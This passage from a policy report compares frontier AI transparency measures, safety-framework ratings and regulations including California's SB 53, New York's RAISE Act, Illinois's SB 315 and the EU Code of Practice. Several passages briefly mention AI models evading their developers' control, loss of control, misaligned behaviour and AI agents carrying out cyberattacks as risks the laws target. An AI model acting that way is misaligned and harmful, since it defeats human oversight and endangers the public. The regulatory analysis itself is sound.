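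The evidence therefore supports the claim that several leading companies became less open, but not that the industry as a whole became 17 points less transparent. A new edition with the same indicators would be a better test, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. A journal published the existing paper in 2026, so citations to Wan and colleagues (2026) refer to the same scores. Those scores are best treated as a baseline from before the new laws took full effect. Wan and colleagues expect later scores on training data to rise because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

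### American, Chinese and European companies

The nine American companies averaged 43 points and the other four averaged 35.5. The official results page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the higher American average as a finding, but notes that American companies also had the two lowest scores. Most of the American lead comes from IBM. Without it, the American average is 36.5, one point above the others.

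Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies, averaged 29, and Mistral, the only company from the European Union, scored 18. The index team wrote the reports for all three, which puts them at a disadvantage. Reports written by companies averaged 54 points and those written by the team averaged 25, partly because the team could use only public information. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. The fairest comparison for the Chinese companies is with Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI, the three American companies whose reports the team wrote. Those three averaged just under 25, about four points less than the Chinese companies. The groups are too small to show that Chinese companies are more open, but the comparison shows that the raw averages mean little.

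The indicators may also suit American companies better. A Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may reflect Western practice. For example, a Chinese company might answer to its government through legal duties that the index does not recognise as oversight. They also say that they have too few companies to draw detailed conclusions about geography. Mistral is the only European company scored, and the Chinese average covers only two companies because Baidu, 01.AI and Zhipu AI declined or did not reply when the team approached them.

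### Scoring promises and scoring safety

Unlike the index, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the written promises in 12 safety frameworks. The researchers, who work or worked at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They score each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more for a firm commitment than for a statement that a company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

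A high score would not mean that a company keeps its promises or that the promises are good. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, despite promising in its framework to share test results. They add that a company can earn credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

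The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety practices more directly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six domains and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

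| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Framework rating, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | No framework | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No framework | F |
| Mistral | 18 | No framework | F |

The ninth company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), received a D-. The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one line but as a C in its tables.

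Anthropic leads this group on all three measures, but the other companies' rankings vary between them. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta for transparency but failed the safety index. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. Meta did worse than Google DeepMind when experts considered a wider range of evidence.

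Scoring disclosure is different from scoring safety. If a company's model causes serious harm and the company publishes a full account, it could gain a point in the transparency index, which has an indicator for disclosing misuse, but lose marks in the safety index, where reviewers consider the harm itself. xAI failed the safety index's domain on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Disclosing more about those images would not have made the model safer, although it might have helped others prevent similar misuse.

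The Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice in its safety index. It relies mainly on public information and assumes that official reports are true. It cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Some indicators are also only distantly related to safety practice. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

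The institute describes inadequate safety as "a global problem, not a regional one", since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. Nine companies are too few to rank the regions, however. Chinese regulation may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises, so the institute gave reviewers a summary of it to make the grading fairer. But the institute did not know whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China, so it was unsure how to weigh the two.

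## California's transparency report and the American laws modelled on it

These indexes can only grade what companies choose to publish. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine some companies that publish too little. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. The largest of them must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

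### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Doing that much computation in three months would take about 32,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

Most of the risk duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer must publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish any risk assessment, however capable the model is. The law's fines also apply only to large developers.

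A compute threshold lets a company tell before training whether it will be covered. However, De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it is only a screen. As training methods become more efficient, developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing, and a small amount of extra training can change what a model can do. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but late amendments removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

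The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
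- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes harms that build up over many incidents, whatever their total, and risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a human hacker directs a model step by step. Anthropic and OpenAI both report on their models' hacking skills in general, but a company that followed the definition strictly could limit its report to attacks that a model carries out by itself.

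### What a transparency report must contain

A developer must publish the report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include seven items, none of which concerns the model's dangers: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

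Large developers must also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their safety framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, so most companies do not need a new kind of document. Each large developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a change to a model is substantial enough to require a report. These criteria affect how often a company must report if it releases a new version every few months.

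SB 53 does not require a developer to describe its test methods. The four summaries can omit the number of questions in a test, the version of the model, how testers elicited its capabilities, the scores of human experts and the margin of error, all of which belong in a system card under STREAM. A company could arguably comply by writing that it had tested whether its model could help make biological weapons, that the model had stayed below the company's threshold, and that no outsiders had taken part. Readers would have no means of judging that conclusion. Legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but includes no standard form, and it only encourages developers to match the industry's best practices.

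Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains much more than the law requires of a large developer:

| Required summary | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Assessments under the framework | Tests of help with known and novel weapons, among others, measured against the company's thresholds |
| Results | Individual scores, some with pass marks set in advance, and a conclusion for each threshold |
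| Involvement of outside evaluators | Outside testing of risks such as autonomous action, but no outside assessment disclosed for chemical and biological weapons |
| Other steps under the framework | Classifiers, limits on who can be exempted from them, payments for reports of weaknesses, and protection of the weights |

Anthropic also explained who can use Mythos 5.1, as the rule on restrictions requires. The third row, on outside evaluators, is the weakest. A developer can comply without hiring any, since it only has to state how far they were involved. But if a card doesn't mention outside evaluators when discussing a risk, readers have to guess that there were none. Stating whether they were involved for each risk would be more useful and would take little effort.

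The comparison also shows that compliance is weak evidence of quality. Reviewers criticised the small number of experts and the limited computing budget, but neither would put the card in breach of SB 53, and Anthropic could have avoided the second criticism by not disclosing the budget.

### How a company's promises become binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses mitigations, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. The company decides what to promise on each subject, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises.

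The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer and a much smaller share of the market leaders' revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The same maximum applies whether a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

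A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Binding promises therefore give companies a reason to promise less or write vaguely. The risk of bad publicity discourages this, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This should help readers tell whether a developer removed a trade secret or dangerous information, which they often cannot tell from voluntary cards. But SB 53 does not require an independent party to confirm that a redaction was justified.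 Large developers also send their summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so the public does not see them.

Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as the one SB 53 requires and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If it broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, California could not fine it for failing to follow its framework. The state might still have a case if Anthropic had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

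### Disputes over compliance

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

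The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have complied even if the safeguards would have been a good idea. Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that legislators gave voluntary frameworks legal force but left companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check their own compliance.

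California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), he alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold OpenAI legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A transparency report would have done little to prevent such attacks, because a developer does not have to publish one until it releases a model. SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so the state can still sue over unsafe conduct under those laws.

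### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have regulated developers' conduct more directly. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company may release a model that it considers very dangerous if its own framework allows the release and the company reports its assessment honestly.

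Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in a passage quoted in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. He then set up the expert group whose report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended "trust but verify". The Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and as a light-touch approach that relies on transparency.

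### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, follow California's law closely. METR, the evaluation group, compared the three in a guide that it updated in July 2026. The main differences are as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
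| Compute and revenue thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Ten subjects | More detail required | Same ten subjects as California |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York and Illinois also require companies to report serious incidents sooner than California requires. A company can probably use one thorough system card in all three states, since the required contents are nearly the same.

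One rule in Illinois's SB 315 could make reports easier to compare. Large developers must provide their four summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect results from many companies automatically. But SB 315 does not specify which fields or units to use. If one company listed a score for each test and another gave a single paragraph of text, both files could be machine-readable, but a computer could not compare them.

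The larger change is that each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit it. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the company. The company pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the results. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, although the company may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, and explains its own methods and evidence. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

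METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required transparency reports. The audit does not require anyone to decide whether the model is safe. For Mythos 5.1, for example, an auditor could check that Anthropic had carried out the assessments in its framework and put the promised safeguards in place, but would not have to decide whether 0.80 was a sensible mark for the planning exercises or whether a handful of experts was enough. A company with weak standards could pass by following them.

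Procedure and safety are sometimes hard to separate. The audit covers all the duties in the same section of SB 315, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to consider whether a company had a reasonable basis for claiming that a risk was low. It is hard to predict how far auditors will go, since the first audits are more than a year away.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a more demanding kind of audit, in which auditors rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a system audit of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If auditors adopted these levels, readers would know how thorough each audit had been. In Illinois, an auditor could write "compliant" after either a brief review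 of documents or months of investigation, and readers would have to check the description of methods to tell which.

The Illinois audit partly solves the problem of redactions. Someone outside the company will see the missing material, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for details that are too dangerous to publish. But the auditor does not have to state whether each redaction hides something that would change a reader's view of the risk. The company also chooses its auditor. According to CalMatters, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep getting work. The ban on financial interests does not remove that pressure.

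### Arguments for and against starting with disclosure

The most detailed defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need to avoid both mistakes. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

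This defence comes from people close to the policy. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also helped write the 2025 report on which SB 53 is based, and one of his co-authors now works at the state office that receives incident reports. But they write that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also leave open how detailed frameworks should be, and that detail will largely determine how useful the reports are.

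The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, supports mandatory transparency for a similar reason. He calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. System cards provide some evidence for this. Human experts were a useful comparison in 2025, but some models have since overtaken them, so a law that fixed 2025's test methods would already need revision. This is a reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require developers to report the number of questions or the version of the model, which readers will need whatever the test is.

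Critics who want stronger rules object that California has so far relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks if they report violations, but this only helps when someone inside the company has noticed a problem and is willing to report it.

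California has since begun to fill this gap. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026, he released recommendations from a state review with four outside experts. The recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's development, set minimum standards for every company, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Audits and the ability to shut a model down were also central features of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

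Some of the recommendations would also change what companies report. According to CalMatters, these include requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and setting state standards for transparency. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. These proposals are not law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a bill passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Legislators could speed this up with a two-thirds vote or a special session.

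Other critics worry that states are passing too many AI laws. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares state AI rules to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that an industry representative told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws would hurt startups. This objection may hold for AI laws in general, but it is less convincing for these three laws. Startups with revenue below $500 million escape most of the duties, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements. The objection would become stronger if California adopted its own technical standards and other states wrote different ones.

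### Secret reviews and pending bills in Washington

The federal government's approach is different: officials examine a model before release, but the public learns little. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency designs a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, a developer can first ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government decides using classified tests, with no public standard and no deadline for an answer, so a developer would find it hard to challenge the result.

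De Mooy writes that by August the White House had said it would keep the whole framework secret. She accepts that some tests should be classified but argues that the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limits, and annual figures on how many models it has reviewed and the outcomes. Export controls have long worked this way, with public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware and classified methods of assessment. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

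The arrangement is formally voluntary, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. The Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. It never published its criteria, so a reader of the companies' system cards could not have predicted either decision or checked the reasons for it.

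The order leaves the state laws in place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it does not address overriding them or setting a national disclosure standard, although the administration had named both as priorities six months earlier. In September, the White House added an accord with the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to CBS News, the non-binding accord asks them to monitor their models' capabilities and use independent auditors.

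Several bills in Congress would create binding duties. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, includes transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Tam (2026) reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the proposals for mandatory audits, testing or incident reporting had become law by late November.

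A federal law could add to the state duties or override them, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June, OpenAI proposed a middle course, which Khan (2026) examines in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under this "reverse federalism", Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let Congress override state rules only if the federal law met a set of minimum conditions, and only on the specific subjects it covered.

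Neither outcome looks imminent. Wiblin reports that a federal override of the state laws is effectively impossible before the new Congress meets and unlikely to win enough votes afterwards. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he adds that strict federal rules would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to survive a presidential veto. For now, the state laws are the main binding American rules on what developers must publish. If Congress overrode them without imposing its own disclosure duty, an American company could again release a model without a system card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

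## The European Union's model report to the AI Office

The European Union asks developers for much more detail than any American state does, but most of it goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to file a Safety and Security Model Report (the "EU Model Report") with the European Commission's AI Office for each new model.

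### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. Every company that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, share information with businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if their model has "systemic risk", which is risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, these developers must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. If a model was on the market before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

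The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. METR points out that the AI Office can exempt a model above the compute threshold or include one below it.

This discretion may become important. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with it, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computing power, and give companies a fast way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, the AI Office could receive reports on many models that are well behind the frontier.

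### Who signed the Code

The Commission published the Code in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's list of signatories in spring 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It named 22 other companies, but the safety chapter matters only to the few that build the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were not on the list, and Meta still had not signed by the end of July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

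A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must either comply with a European harmonised standard or show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". But the EU Model Report comes from the Code, and the Act does not require Meta to produce one in that form. The AI Office could therefore receive reports with matching contents from OpenAI and Google, and evidence from Meta that is organised differently.

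### What the report contains

Commitment 7 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the contents of the model report. The report begins by describing the model, including its architecture, abilities, training method and data, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also describe how people use the model, including to build, oversee or test other models, and explain how the safeguards and risks differ between versions. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this would mean explaining how much risk the looser safeguards add.

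The description also includes a specification of how the company wants the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives before each conversation. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking a specification against the company's advertisements, its safety framework and the tests in its report. For instance, if the company advertises an ability that the specification doesn't mention, the specification could be incomplete.

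Next, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and how large a safety margin it allowed. The margin should cover possibilities such as weak elicitation in the tests or users getting around the safeguards. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The three system cards from 2025 contained nothing this concrete.

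Companies set their own standards for acceptable risk. For each of the main risks, the Code requires measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, but each company decides where to set them. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so every report on a released model should conclude that they are, and the AI Office has to judge the reasoning behind that conclusion.

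The risk analysis must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, along with any other systemic risks the company identifies. For each, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either numbers or a word such as "moderate". If one company gave a probability and another wrote "moderate", the AI Office could not tell from the estimates alone which risk was greater. The company must also compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have brought out the model's full capabilities.

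The rules on evaluations cover much of what McCaslin and colleagues ask for in STREAM. A company must report all results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Five samples are enough to show what a test is like, but they will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time, the chance that five random samples include one is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to detect rare but severe failures.

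The Code is stricter about outside testing than the law behind it. CSIS notes that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations, but the Code's signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. The exceptions are when the model is about as safe as an earlier one or when the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The report must include the evaluators' own reports where available and explain why the company chose those evaluators, or explain why there were none.

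The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had only 16 weekdays between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release. OpenAI did not necessarily break the Code, because the 20-day figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

The company must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. For security, it must state which attackers it intends to keep out. These must at least include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This is one of the few common standards in the Code, and it lets the AI Office compare two companies' defences against the same attacker. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next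 six months and report any technical advance that could change the risks more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

The public versions are much thinner:

| | EU Model Report, for the AI Office | EU summary, for the public where necessary | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification, and what would undermine it | Not specified | Not required |
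| Test results | All relevant results, with methods | High-level description | Summary |
| Sample answers | At least five per relevant test | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Available reports, and reasons for the choice or absence | Not specified | Extent of involvement |
| Safeguards | Full description, with limitations | High-level description | Summary of other steps under the framework |
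| Plans for the next six months | High-level description | Not specified | Not required |
| Permitted redactions | Only where national security law requires them | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance |

### Deadlines, updates and "similarly safe" models

The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, so it does not approve models in advance. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risk. Customers could then be using the model for three weeks before officials see the complete test results.

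Companies must update the report if they have reason to believe that their justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or when better test methods cast doubt on earlier results. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, such as by training it further or giving it new tools, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. Its most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes with reasons. Including the same information in system cards would help their readers too.

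A model needs less scrutiny if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already gone through the full process. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Such a model needs no outside evaluation or public summary, and can skip the six-monthly update. This saves work when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, for example.

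However, similar scores are weak evidence of similar ability, as the o1 and o3 results on the virology test showed. The Code lets companies use lightweight benchmarks for this comparison, though it tells them to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors. Small differences could also add up, because companies may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and a model approved this way could apparently become the reference for the next one. McCaslin and colleagues warned about this kind of drift.

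### Secrecy and candour

Companies have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company could read this condition narrowly and conclude that publication is unnecessary, since the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risks itself. Publication is nearly always necessary on a broader reading, because outside researchers find flaws that officials and companies miss. The Code does not settle which reading is right or set a deadline for publishing, and the company makes the initial decision on whether to publish.

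The choice makes little practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose system cards already contain more than a high-level description. It matters more for companies that publish little, as xAI did with Grok 4. California's law now requires large developers to publish a summary, but a company below its compute or revenue threshold could be subject only to the EU's conditional rule.

The main argument for confidentiality is that it lets companies report more. They can explain how attackers got around a safeguard without teaching others to do the same, and describe training methods without helping competitors. They can also express doubts that journalists or opposing lawyers might use against them. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, which makes it easier to insist on nearly unredacted reports.

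This argument is convincing about technical detail, since few companies would publish their development plans for the next six months. It is less convincing about candour, because the AI Office can also punish companies. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. After that statement, lawyers might advise companies to word their reports carefully. Some companies have also admitted embarrassing facts in their public system cards. Outsiders cannot compare the filings with public cards, so they cannot tell whether companies are franker in private.

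Because the report is confidential, outsiders cannot check it. If no outsiders assessed the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, for example, the Code would require Anthropic to explain why to the AI Office, but readers of the card cannot tell whether it gave a reason or whether the reason was good. If the computing budget for Anthropic's RNA test had appeared only in a confidential report, outside reviewers could not have questioned it, and the AI Office would have had to notice the problem itself.

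The AI Office has limited staff to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people days before enforcement began. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

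Even with full access, officials may find reports hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce the law using companies' own definitions. Companies decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism applies better to what the public sees than to what signatories owe the regulator, because the Code requires them to explain how they decided to proceed and to keep a record of other key decisions, which the AI Office can request. But knowing the reasons for two companies' choices doesn't give the regulator a common scale for comparing their results.

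The Code gives outsiders some other ways to check a company's claims. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators do not get to see the company's report.

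Members of the public have fewer ways to report a suspected breach. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties. Businesses that build on a model can complain through a separate channel, and people who work with a developer can report suspected breaches anonymously. Outside the AI Office, these insiders are the most likely to know whether a confidential model report is accurate.

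As another partial solution, the AI Office could publish an attestation for each report. The Code does not require this, because it binds only the companies that sign it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and order companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

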